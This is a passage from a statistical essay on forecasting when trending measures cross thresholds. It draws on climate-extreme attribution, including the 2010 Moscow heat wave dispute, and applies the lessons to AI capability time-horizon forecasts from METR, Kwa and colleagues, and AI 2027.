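If we fit a line to 36 months of a random walk with monthly shocks of 0.5 doublings, the residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.8 doublings, which looks like modest scatter around a clear trend. Standard regression formulas give the slope a standard error of 0.012 doublings a month, but the true figure is 0.091, more than seven times as large. The formulas understate the error because they assume independent deviations, while a random walk's deviations persist from month to month.

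The line also gives the wrong starting point. At the end of the record, the latest value is typically 1.1 doublings away from the line. In a random walk that gap persists, but a forecaster who expects the series to return to the line ignores it. At 0.25 doublings a month, the gap makes the forecast date wrong by 4.4 months, too late if the latest value is above the line and too early if it is below. In both cases the forecast range is too narrow, and this can't be seen from the chart.

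### Standardising on a reference period

Climate scientists often express temperatures as a number of standard deviations from the mean of a fixed reference period, such as 1951 to 1980, so that they can count "3-sigma" summers across places with very different climates. In *Quantifying changes in climate variability and extremes*, Sippel, Zscheischler and colleagues (2015) found that this procedure makes extremes appear to increase even when nothing has changed.

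One simulation generated 10,000 series of 60 independent normal values with no trend and standardised each series with the mean and standard deviation of its first 30 values. In the second half of the series, values above two standard deviations were 29.1% too common (a chance of 2.9% instead of 2.3%), and values above three standard deviations were 131.0% too common (0.31% instead of 0.13%). Extremes were too rare in the first half, so the number of values above two standard deviations rose by 48.2% from the first half to the second.

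This happens because 30 values give only rough estimates of the mean and standard deviation. In some series the estimated standard deviation is too small, so ordinary later values look extreme. An extreme value inside the reference period raises the standard deviation it is divided by, so it looks less extreme. Sippel explains in *How to quantify changes in climate extremes without inducing artefacts?* that the standardised values follow a different distribution in each period. The later ones follow a t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal.

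Since that distribution is known, the correction is simple. With 30 reference values, a later value must exceed 2.12 estimated standard deviations to count as a 2-sigma event, and 3.32 to count as a 3-sigma one. For series with a trend, Sippel and colleagues use a t-distribution with a shifted centre, which requires estimating the trend. A rising trend after the reference period reduces the relative error in high extremes, because genuine exceedances become common.

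After the correction, hot summer months had still become much more common on land in the northern hemisphere, but the increase was slower and smoother than in earlier counts. An earlier study had also reported that normalised temperature variability had grown. Sippel and colleagues reproduced an increase of 12.9%, but the correction reduced it to about 6%, and it was no longer statistically significant.

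AI records are shorter, so the error would be larger. With 12 reference observations, 3-sigma events after the reference period are more than five times as common as the normal distribution implies. A chart of "surprising" model releases, judged against an early baseline, would show more and more surprises even if the scatter never changed.

### How many records a trend produces

Counting records is another way to separate a trend from the scatter around it. If a series has no trend and its values are independent, each of the first n values is equally likely to be the highest, so the nth value is a record with probability 1/n. In the last ten years of a 100-year series, the expected number of records is

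1/91 + 1/92 + … + 1/100 = 0.105

Researchers compare observed counts with this stationary benchmark, as *An increase in global daily precipitation records in response to global warming* does for daily rainfall.

With a rising trend, older values are easier to beat. If the latest deviation is z standard deviations, it beats the value from k steps ago as long as that value's deviation was below z + kb/s, where b/s is the slope-to-noise ratio. The chance of a record at the nth observation is therefore

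P(record) = ∫ f(z) · F(z + b/s) · F(z + 2b/s) … F(z + (n − 1)b/s) dz

where f is the density of a deviation and F its cumulative distribution. In the running example the ratio is 0.5, and the chance settles at about 51% a month. On the trend that is a tenth as steep it settles at about 10%. Without a trend it would be under 3% by month 36 and still falling. A run of new records is thus normal for a measure that rises as fast as the time horizon, and it isn't evidence of acceleration.

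The shape of the trend also matters. In *On record-breaking extremes*, Rahmstorf (2011) simulated a climate that cools and then warms symmetrically, so that a straight line fitted to it is flat. The curve's amplitude was one standard deviation of the noise. By the end of the series, records were more than three times as common as in a stationary climate, and about two thirds of the records in the last decade came from the changing climate.

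Rahmstorf then discarded the cooling half, leaving a strong upward trend. The ratio hardly changed. A record now had only half as many earlier values to beat, but this was also true in the stationary climate used for comparison.

### The dispute over Moscow's July

In 2010, western Russia had its hottest July since at least 1880. Two groups of scientists disagreed about whether a warming trend had made this more likely.

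Dole, Hoerling and colleagues (2011), in *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?*, fitted a straight line to July temperatures across western Russia from 1880 to 2009 and found a total change of −0.1 °C. The averages for the two halves of that period did not differ significantly either. They concluded that the heat wave was mainly due to natural variability, in particular a persistent high-pressure system that blocked the usual flow of air.

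The climate scientists Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou used the July series from Moscow itself. They fitted a smooth curve, added random noise with the same variance as the observed deviations and counted the records in 100,000 simulated series. Their calculation gave 0.47 expected heat records in the last decade, compared with 0.105 in a stationary climate. The share of expected records due to the trend was

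(0.47 − 0.105) / 0.47 = 78%

This figure came from data for 1910 to 2009. With the full series from 1880, it was just over 80%. They left July 2010 out of the trend because including it could have biased the result towards their conclusion. Painting (2011), in *Extreme Events Increase With Global Warming*, reports that the share was 88% with 2010 included, so adding that single point to the fit raised the share by ten percentage points.

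#### Why the trends differed

In *The Moscow Warming Hole*, a blog post about their paper, Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011) give two reasons for the disagreement. The first is an adjustment for urban heat. Cities are warmer than their surroundings, so a growing city can create a false warming trend. One standard dataset corrected for this by lowering Moscow's trend in every month by the same 1.8 °C over 130 years. But Moscow's urban heat occurs mostly in winter, and the uniform correction turned a strong July warming into a slight cooling. Satellite data, which don't depend on city thermometers, showed July warming of 1.4 °C over a wide area around the city from 1979 to 2009.

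NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency where Dole worked, tested this explanation with newly released station data. Its *Ongoing Scientific Assessment of the 2010 Western Russia Heatwave* (2011) confirms that the adjustment reduced Moscow's July trend from +0.9 °C over 130 years to zero. However, the average of 17 stations across western Russia showed slight cooling with or without the adjustment, so the adjustment doesn't explain why Dole and colleagues found no trend for the region.

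The second and more important reason is the shape of the trend. July temperatures in Moscow rose until about 1940, fell slightly until about 1980 and then rose again. A straight line averages out these phases, but a curve shows the warming after 1980, which produced nearly all of the extra expected records. NOAA found warming from 1979 to 2009 in every available dataset for the region, at 0.20 to 0.49 °C a decade. So the two groups could agree about most of the data and still disagree about the trend.

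#### Pielke's objection

Pielke (2011), a political scientist who often criticised climate research, accused Rahmstorf and Coumou of cherry-picking. Their analysis started around 1911, just after a warm spell and at the beginning of a cool one, and he wrote that they had not reported how the result depended on this choice. They replied that the paper gave both figures, 78% from 1910 and just over 80% from 1880. Starting earlier gives the higher figure because a new record is less likely in a longer stationary series. An early start date also generally matters little, since a new record only has to beat the previous one, which in Moscow dated from 1938.

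The reply settles the original complaint. Pielke later wrote that colleagues had suggested a better version of it, in which the real cut-off was "more like 1980" because earlier data hardly affected the result. Rahmstorf and Coumou would largely accept that description, since they say that the warming after 1980 drives the result. That leaves open whether 30 years of warming are a trend or a slow natural swing.

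Rahmstorf and Coumou checked that the deviations from their curve looked like independent noise. This check is necessary, but it can't show what caused the warming, because a flexible curve also fits slow natural swings and leaves independent noise behind. Evidence about the cause has to come from elsewhere. NOAA noted that western Russia had warming trends of similar size and significance that ended around 1940. But the average of 22 climate models driven mainly by human emissions gave warming of 0.40 °C a decade for 1979 to 2009, well within the observed range.

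The result is quite sensitive to the choice of trend. In a comment under Rahmstorf's post, Christopher Hogan reported rerunning the simulation with the recent trend scaled down to end no higher than its 1930s peak. The share due to the trend fell from 81% to 72%, and to 54% when the trend ended another half a degree lower.

#### Two questions about one event

The groups also asked partly different questions. Dole and colleagues studied the size of the heat wave, while Rahmstorf and Coumou asked how often a record of any size would occur, as Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012) point out in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*. In climate model simulations, a heat wave like that of 2010 came once in 99 years under the conditions of the 1960s and once in 33 years under those of the 2000s. The same change made a 33-year heat wave only about 1 °C hotter, out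 of a total of more than 5 °C above normal. So the size of the heat wave could be mostly natural even though warming made such an event three times as likely.

Otto and colleagues also estimated return periods from observations since 1950. They assumed that the region warms in proportion to the global average temperature, rather than fitting a curve to the Russian data. July 2010 was about a 1,000-year event without the trend and about a 250-year event with it, although the 95% interval for the second estimate reaches down to 90 years. Tying the trend to a less noisy series makes it less likely to follow chance variation in the local data. Someone forecasting AI capability could similarly tie the trend to computing power or research spending, if the link to capability were well established.

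None of these scientists disputed that one can separate a trend from noise and then count records. Apart from the difference between size and frequency, they disagreed about which trend the data contained, and a better formula for the noise would not have resolved that disagreement.

### A test for each error

Removing the trend can make the forecast date too early or too late, depending on the error made. For a series that rises towards a threshold, the table lists each error's usual effect on the date and a test that can reveal the error.

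| Error | Effect on the date | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Trend not restored | Far too late | Use the model to calculate the chance of exceeding today's trend level today. It should be about 50%. |
| Raw data pooled as stationary | Far too late | Drop the oldest third of the data. The return period should barely change. |
| Trend too flexible | Late because the spread is too small; early or late if the end of the curve bends | Predict each observation from a curve fitted to the others. The errors should be little larger than the residuals. |
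| Trend too stiff | Late if growth has sped up, early if it has slowed | Look at the latest residuals. They should not all have the same sign. |
| Trend fitted through a record | Too early | Refit without the record and compare the dates. |
| Spread grows with the level | Too late | Plot the size of the residuals against the fitted trend. |
| Best systems pull away from the average | Too late | Fit a separate trend to the 90th percentile and compare the slopes. |
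| Scatter added to a frontier trend | Too early | Check that about half of all scores are above the trend line. |
| Line fitted to a random walk | Early or late, with too narrow a range | Hide the end of the record and see whether forecast errors grow with the lead time. |
| Spread taken from a short reference period | Makes later surprises look too common | Apply the same steps to simulated series with no trend. |

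Several of these tests are weak with a dozen observations. A forecaster may also make more than one error. For instance, a trend that follows a recent record makes the forecast date earlier, while the shrunken residuals make it later, so the final date can look reasonable by accident.

Simulation can test the whole procedure. The forecaster generates a thousand artificial histories, each as short as the real one, from a model with a known trend and known scatter, then applies every step, including the choice of curve, to each history. In the running example, the resulting dates should average about 13.0 months. Repeating the simulation with accumulating shocks shows how wrong the procedure would be if deviations from the trend don't fade.

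## Allowing for an uncertain slope, curve and threshold

The running example has so far treated the trend and threshold as known, with a level of 16 hours today, a doubling every 4 months and a threshold of 167 hours. A real forecaster has to estimate the level and slope from a short record, judge whether growth will stay exponential, and sometimes guess the threshold too. For AI time horizons, uncertainty about these usually shifts the crossing date more than independent scatter around a known trend does.

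### The crossing date as a ratio

On a logarithmic scale the trend is a straight line. If it stands at a today, rises by b a month and has to reach c, the trend-crossing date is

t* = (c − a)/b

The time to the threshold is the remaining gap divided by the slope, so equal errors in the slope in either direction have unequal effects on the date. Suppose the forecaster estimates the slope from the last 12 monthly observations and gets 0.25 doublings a month, with a standard error of 0.042. The 95% interval for the slope then runs from 0.168 to 0.332. Dividing the gap of 3.38 doublings by these two slopes gives 20.1 and 10.2 months. The date could therefore be 6.6 months later than the central estimate of 13.5 months, but only 3.3 months earlier.

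This calculation treats today's level as exact, although the forecaster estimates it from the same 12 observations. The statistician Edgar Fieller found an interval for ratios of this kind, which tests every possible date in turn. If the line really reaches the threshold at time t, then c − a − bt is zero, and its estimate should be close to zero. Fieller's interval contains every t for which

(c − â − b̂t)² ≤ k² · V(t)

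The hats mark estimates, V(t) is the squared standard error of the fitted line at time t, and k is 1.96 for a 95% interval when the size of the scatter is known. For n observations with scatter s,

V(t) = s² · (1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)

where t̄ is the average observation time and S is the sum of squared distances from it. The fitted line thus becomes less certain with distance from the middle of the record. In the example, solving the quadratic gives 8.7 to 22.9 months. If the forecaster has to estimate the scatter as well, k rises to 2.23 and the interval widens to between 8.3 and 25.0 months.

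The interval has an upper end only if the slope is more than k standard errors above zero. With six observations and the same estimated slope, the slope barely meets this condition, and the interval runs from 5.7 months to 21 years. With five observations, the interval starts at 4.9 months and has no end, because the data can't rule out a flat trend that never reaches the threshold. It also includes dates more than five years in the past, when a falling line would have crossed the threshold. If the data are weaker still, every date can pass the test.

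### Why the average date can be infinite

A common shortcut is to draw slopes from a normal distribution, convert each one to a crossing date and average the dates. That average isn't finite, even when the estimated slope is six standard errors above zero, as it is with 12 observations.

The reason is that the normal density at a slope of zero, f, is tiny but positive. Slopes between 0.001 and 0.002 have a probability of at least 0.001f, and each implies a wait of at least 3.38/0.002 = 1,690 months, so together they add at least 1.69f months to the average. The band from 0.0005 to 0.001 is half as wide, but its waits are twice as long, so it adds at least another 1.69f. Each further halving adds at least the same amount, so the total has no limit. Negative slopes give crossing dates in the past, which leaves the average undefined.

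With 12 observations, a simulation of 10,000 draws would not reveal the problem, because slopes this close to zero are almost never drawn. With six observations, 1.8% of the drawn slopes are negative, and the average can change greatly from one run to the next.

Medians and other quantiles don't have this problem. The median time to crossing is the gap divided by the median slope, and the 10th percentile of the time is the gap divided by the 90th percentile of the slope. If today's level is known, the median in the example is 13.5 months and the central 80% runs from 11.1 to 17.2 months. Draws with a flat or falling trend should stay in the count as paths that never cross.

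The average crossing time is finite if the forecaster draws the doubling time, rather than the slope, from a normal distribution. Two forecasters with nearly the same median and range can therefore report different averages, one finite and one infinite, only because they make different assumptions about slopes that nobody has observed.

### Slope errors grow with the distance

In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods. The table applies them to a current horizon of 16 hours, with thresholds of one working month and 2,000 hours (about one working year).

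| Models used | Doubling time | 16 to 167 hours | 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 301 days | 620 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 443 days | 913 days |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 665 days | 1,369 days |

The dates for the 167-hour threshold span almost exactly a year. The dates for the 2,000-hour threshold span just over two years, because the gap to that threshold is 2.06 times as large and the effect of any slope error on the date grows with the gap.

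Independent deviations don't have this effect, because only the observations near the crossing matter. With a known trend that doubles every 4 months, the date of the first crossing has a standard deviation of about 1.5 months for either threshold. Accumulating shocks have an intermediate effect. With them, the standard deviation of the crossing date grows with the square root of the gap, from 7.4 months for the nearer threshold to 10.6 months for the farther one.

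A mistake in the level moves the date by the same amount however distant the threshold is. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1 model, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, a one-month horizon was 4.8 years away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would make it 4.8 years later.

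### How the window sets the slope

All three doubling times come from straight lines fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, so they differ because of which AI models each fit includes. A longer window includes the slower growth of earlier years, while a shorter one follows recent growth more closely but leaves fewer points, spread over less time. With evenly spaced observations, halving the window makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large.

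For models since 2023, METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which puts the 167-hour crossing between 362 and 545 days away. Neither of the other two doubling times falls within the 107-to-161-day interval. The interval reflects how much the estimate might change with a new set of tasks, but not with a different starting year, so quoting it alone leaves out the larger uncertainty, which comes from the choice of starting year. METR gives no interval for the window that starts in 2024.

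Models near the start or end of a window have the most influence on the slope of the line fitted to it. When METR enlarged its task suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. GPT-4 is at the start of the window that begins in 2023 and GPT-5 is near the end, so the line became steeper and the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. The steeper slope alone brings the 167-hour crossing forward by 117 days. The slope since 2019 barely changed, partly because GPT-4 is in the middle of that longer record and partly because METR kept its old estimates for earlier models.

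How task lengths are measured can also change the slope. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024 models. The SWE-bench annotators had probably underestimated how long the easiest problems take people, which makes the weaker models' horizons too short and the line too steep. Resampling the same tasks can't reveal this kind of error.

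### What a break in 2024 would mean

The three slopes would make sense if growth sped up in 2024. Kwa and colleagues found that o3, from early 2025, lay above their long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, but they had too few recent models to tell a new trend from noise. They recommended a formal test for a change in slope. Such a test has to account for how the break date was chosen, because someone who tries many dates and keeps the one with the most striking change will find an apparent break too often. Simulating records without a break, and searching each in the same way, shows how often this happens.

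For a forecaster, it matters what kind of break it was:

- If growth sped up for good, the data from before 2024 are no guide to the future slope. An 89-day doubling time puts the crossing 301 days away.
- If 2024 brought a one-off gain, the horizon keeps that gain but returns to the old pace, and the crossing is 665 days away. Kwa and colleagues consider this possible. Training models to carry out long sequences of actions may have produced easy gains that will run out, although they think it more likely that such training raises the growth rate.
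- If recent models were only lucky, the horizon also falls back to the old line. For each doubling that it now stands above that line, the crossing comes another 196.5 days later.

Other evidence supports a speed-up but not necessarily the steepest slope. Epoch AI's index also accelerated in 2024. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on that index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, which matches METR's slope since 2023 better than its slope since 2024.

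METR published these three figures before March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, refitted the public data in October and found a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 (95% interval 102 to 154). They left out models above 16 hours, as METR's warning suggests, though excluding models because they scored high also lowers the slope a little.

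Malo and colleagues' trend, fitted from 2023 onward, reaches 167 hours in September 2027. Resampling the models 10,000 times gave a ten-month range, from April 2027 (5%) to February 2028 (95%). Starting the fit in 2019 delayed the date by 14 months, to November 2028, so the start year mattered more than the choice of models within the period. The range leaves out uncertainty about the start year and any error from METR's selection of tasks.

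#### A possible second break

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a more recent acceleration at a single company, measured with Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

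The estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analysis choices, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. If the running example's 4-month doubling time was the pace before the break, and horizons sped up as much as the index, the trend would cross the threshold after 7.1 months, with a range of 4.7 to 12.3 months across the analysis choices.

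In the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in slope, but argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

How far a forecast should extend the acceleration depends on its cause. METR attributes most of it to AI's help with research, which could continue or grow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, the pace may drop when spending stops accelerating.

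### Curves that steepen or level off

Suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes D months, and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

D · (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

With D = 4 and r = 0.9, n doublings take 40 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. This total never exceeds 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at 40 months. The horizon crosses the 167-hour threshold after 12.0 months, compared with 13.5 if the doubling time were constant, and reaches 2,000 hours after 20.8 months, compared with 27.9. If each doubling takes only 5% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months, but the 167-hour crossing moves only to 12.7 months. The size of the speed-up therefore matters much more for a distant threshold than for a nearby one.

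Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI system able to complete tasks of any length with at least 50% reliability would, by definition, have an infinite 50% horizon. If anyone ever builds such a system, the trend must first become faster than exponential. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, suggests why this might happen gradually. People complete long projects by planning, remembering and splitting work into parts, and these skills carry over to still longer projects. Going from one second to one day may therefore require more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years.

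Growth could also level off, and if it stops below the threshold, the measure will never cross it. The computing power used to train leading models rose at least 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to early 2025, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it can rise by many more factors of ten within five years. They expect this to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, with better algorithms making up part of the difference.

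Past data hardly distinguish these possibilities. The table compares steady doubling every 4 months, doublings that each take 10% less time, and a logistic curve that starts with 4-month doublings but levels off at 100 hours. All three pass through 16 hours today.

| | Steady doubling | Faster doublings | Levelling at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months ago | 2.0 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.3 hours |
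| 6 months ago | 5.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Today | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| In 12 months | 128 hours | 167 hours | 60 hours |
| In 24 months | 1,024 hours | 6,600 hours | 92 hours |
| Crosses 167 hours | month 13.5 | month 12.0 | never |

Over the past year the curves differ by at most half a doubling, which is the standard deviation of a single observation in the running example. A fitted line can absorb most of that difference through a change in slope. The rest is curvature, which a forecaster can test for by adding a squared time term to the line. The faster curve's curvature would be only about 0.8 standard errors from zero with 24 monthly observations, and about 1.7 with 36, still short of the usual cut-off.

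Kwa and colleagues kept the exponential because it explained at least 96% of the variation with only two parameters, while linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. They considered a double exponential,

log(horizon) = a + b · exp(c · (date + d))

which is almost a straight line when c is small. With only 12 frontier models, they thought the extra parameters would probably fit noise. So their data count against a strong bend, but a mild one would look much the same as no bend at all. METR has a similar objection to logistic curves. Before growth has begun to slow, small changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings.

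The weight on each shape therefore has to come partly from judgement, and the forecast should show that judgement. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20% chance that the horizon levels off so far below 167 hours that no observation will reach that threshold. If the rest of the running example is unchanged, the chance of a crossing falls from 60% to 48% by month 13 and from 84% to 67% by month 14. The median moves from month 13 to month 14. There is no longer a 90th percentile, because the total probability of a crossing cannot exceed 80%.

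### When the threshold itself is uncertain

The threshold is known when a question asks about a published score, but not when it asks about a consequence, such as when AI will match human programmers, because nobody knows what score that requires. This uncertainty is easy to convert into time on a logarithmic scale, since each doubling of the required level delays the crossing by one doubling time. If the threshold might be four times higher, the crossing could come 8 months later at 4 months per doubling, or more than a year later at 196.5 days per doubling.

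The AI Futures Project asked forecasters what horizon would correspond to AI that codes as well as the best humans. One gave a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval from 16 to 4,000 hours, a span of about eight doublings. In the running example, the horizon is already at the low end and would reach the high end in 32 months.

Another forecaster's interval reached 1,200 years because he doubted that METR's tasks represent real work. He thought a very long horizon on them might be needed for a horizon of a few months in practice. At 2,000 working hours a year, 1,200 years is about 17 doublings above 16 hours, or just under six years of growth at four months per doubling.

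Naam's comparison gives some idea of the gap between tests and real work. He estimates that 80% horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those for Google's. Multiplying the threshold by these factors delays the forecast crossing by 20 or 21 months in the running example. This assumes that the ratio is constant, which Naam disputes.

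A forecaster with no idea where the threshold lies can spread the probability evenly over a range on a logarithmic scale. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, did this for the amount of computation needed to discover algorithms as good as the human brain's. His range ran from the amount people had already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, to an upper limit of 10⁴⁵. He expected the total used to grow 1,000-fold by 2030. That growth would cover three of the range's 15 factors of ten, which gives a chance of about 20% of crossing the threshold by then. He halved this to allow for errors in the model.

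This method gives a probability of crossing by a given date instead of a single date. If the threshold in the running example were equally likely to lie anywhere between 16 and 4,000 hours on a logarithmic scale, each doubling would cover about 12.5% of the range. The trend would then have a 42% chance of passing the threshold within 13.5 months. This probability depends on where the range ends, so the upper limit needs its own justification.

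### Combining the uncertainties

Simulation can combine all these doubts in one distribution:

1. Resample the data. Draw tasks and runs with replacement, using the same tasks for every AI system in a draw so that shared errors stay shared. Resample the systems as well.
2. Choose a fitting window, with probabilities that reflect the chance of a lasting break, and fit the level and slope together.
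3. Choose a curve shape and refit it to the same resampled data, because a bent curve implies a different growth rate today.
4. Draw a threshold, if the question doesn't fix one.
5. Simulate a path of future observations from these draws, as for a known trend, and record its first crossing.
6. Repeat this thousands of times. Report the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles if they exist, and the share of paths that never cross.

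The order of the first steps matters because drawing the level and slope separately would lose the link between their errors. The width of the interval also depends on what is resampled. Kwa and colleagues resampled task families, tasks and runs to get their interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time, while Malo and colleagues resampled only the models, so neither interval covers both sources of error. If shocks accumulate, drawing individual models with replacement also understates the slope error, because it treats neighbouring deviations as unrelated. In that case, the forecaster should simulate whole past records from a random walk and refit the trend to each one.

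### Which uncertainty matters most

A forecaster can rank the sources of uncertainty by varying one at a time and holding the others at their central values. Kwa and colleagues did this for the date of a 167-hour horizon, with 10,000 random changes to the data for each source. They varied the tasks, runs and models, the statistical settings, and the human completion times. They found an 80% range about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. They wrote that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real work, neither of which the calculation included.

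The table does the same for the running example. Most rows show central 80% ranges in months from today. The rows for the window and the curve show only the lowest and highest of the alternatives above.

| Source of uncertainty | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Faster doublings or steady ones | 12 to 13.5 | 21 to 28 |
| Independent deviations, trend known | 11 to 15 | 25 to 29 |
| Line fitted to 12 monthly observations | 10 to 19 | 22 to 37 |
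| METR's three windows | 10 to 22 | 20 to 45 |
| Accumulating shocks, trend known | 6 to 23 | 16 to 42 |
| Threshold uncertain by eight doublings | already crossed to 29 | 12 to 44 |

The table omits the possibility that the measure levels off, because that adds a chance of no crossing instead of a range of dates. The ranking also changes with distance from the threshold. When the measure is half a doubling below it, METR's fastest and slowest slopes give dates only about 53 days apart, and the scatter in the next few observations can matter more than the choice of slope.

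Varying one source of uncertainty at a time misses how the sources combine. Raising the threshold by one doubling delays the crossing by 89 days on METR's fastest slope and 196.5 days on its slowest, so a high threshold and slow growth together delay it by more than the sum of their separate effects. To include this interaction, the forecaster can run the full simulation, then fix each source in turn at its central value and see how much the range of dates shrinks. The source that shrinks the range most when fixed is the one to study first. A few more years of consistent measurements will reduce uncertainty about the slope but not about the threshold. Reducing uncertainty about the threshold requires evidence that links test scores to the consequence in question.

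## How published AI milestone forecasts compute their dates

Most published forecasts solve for the date when a chosen trend reaches a chosen threshold, then repeat this with different inputs to get a range. Some use no measured trend and instead assume a chance of success per year or per unit of research effort. Few directly calculate a first-passage date, which is when the measure itself first crosses the threshold.

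### METR's line to one working month

Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, about a month of work, as the threshold for their extrapolation partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI better than most knowledgeable people at month-long tasks would also surpass humans at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. New employees also take roughly a month to start producing value, so a system that can do month-long tasks might be able to learn the context of a job as they do.

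The paper's central date, mid-2029, is when the trend line crosses the threshold. The 80% range around it comes from refitting the line to altered versions of the past data and leaves out scatter in future results. It runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although the introduction gives mid-2031 as the later end. The range is fairly narrow because the data make doubling times much longer than eight months unlikely. Fitting the line to only the seven leading models from 2024 and 2025 puts about half the probability in late 2026 or 2027.

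Leaving out the scatter of future models around the trend line changes the forecast date little here. Kwa and colleagues used 12 leading models released over about six years, roughly one every seven months. If future models arrive at that rate and scatter around the line by half a doubling, the first model crosses the threshold on average about three months after the trend line does, mainly because the line usually reaches the threshold between two releases.

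The date depends more on whether the forecast starts from the trend line or from the latest model. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings short of 167 hours. At 207 days per doubling, a forecast that starts from o3 reaches 167 hours at the end of 2028. METR's date is half a year later, which implies that its trend line was at only about one hour when o3 came out. Forecasting from the line assumes that o3's lead is temporary. If the lead reflects a lasting improvement, the end of 2028 is the better estimate. This comparison is an inference from METR's published figures.

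### A workday, a week, a month and a year

In October 2026, Malo and colleagues used two lines, one fitted to models since 2023 and the other to models since 2019, to estimate when the measure crosses 8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours.

The trend line fitted to data since 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days. It passed a 50% horizon of 8 hours around February 2026, and it reaches 40 hours around December 2026 and 2,000 hours around December 2028. The line fitted to the longer record reaches 40 hours around November 2027.

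Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the one-month crossing from September 2027 to September 2028 with the recent fit, and from November 2028 to August 2030 with the longer fit, which starts in 2019. At 80% success, the working-year crossing falls in January 2030 with the recent fit and August 2032 with the longer one. The one-year delay in the recent fit's one-month crossing is nearly as long as the 14-month delay from using the longer fit at 50% success.

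Malo and colleagues left out horizons above 16 hours, which removed a model from April 2026 with an estimated horizon of 17.4 hours. Their line was at about 10 hours at that date, so the model was about 0.7 doublings ahead of it. If that lead lasts, the crossing dates should be about three months earlier.

Forecasts can also start from a date and estimate the level reached by then. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra describes a forecast she made in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. At a little less than two doublings a year, it would reach just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up, and her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. Since the longest horizon measured so far cannot fall, her forecast also implies an 80% probability of reaching 15 hours by the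 end of the year, 50% for 24 hours and 20% for 40 hours.

### The AI 2027 simulation

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI soon taking over AI research. To support it, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder" for its own use. Such a system can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

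Their time-horizon simulation has five steps:

1. Start from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025.
2. Draw the 80% horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was 10 working years, with an 80% range from 1 month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's was 1.5 months, with a range from 16 to 4,000 hours.
3. Draw the current doubling time, with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% range from 2.5 to 9 months.
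4. Draw the shape of growth. Lifland gave 45% to steady doublings, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more. Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%.
5. Speed up progress as AI contributes more to research. Add about four months to make the system fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models internally than they have released.

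Each run follows a smooth curve, so it first crosses the threshold when its trend does. All the spread in dates comes from uncertainty about the inputs. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039, and Jurkovic's was also in 2027. Lifland's most likely single year was 2026, earlier than his median because the distribution has a long tail of later dates. After considering factors outside their models, both gave later overall medians, 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

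The table shows how the required horizon and the growth shape together affect the forecast date, in months from March 2025. It uses a first doubling time of 4.5 months and omits the adjustments in step 5.

| Required 80% horizon | Steady doublings | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 45 | 29 | 71 |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 73 | 37 | 168 |
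| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 104 | 41 | 365 |

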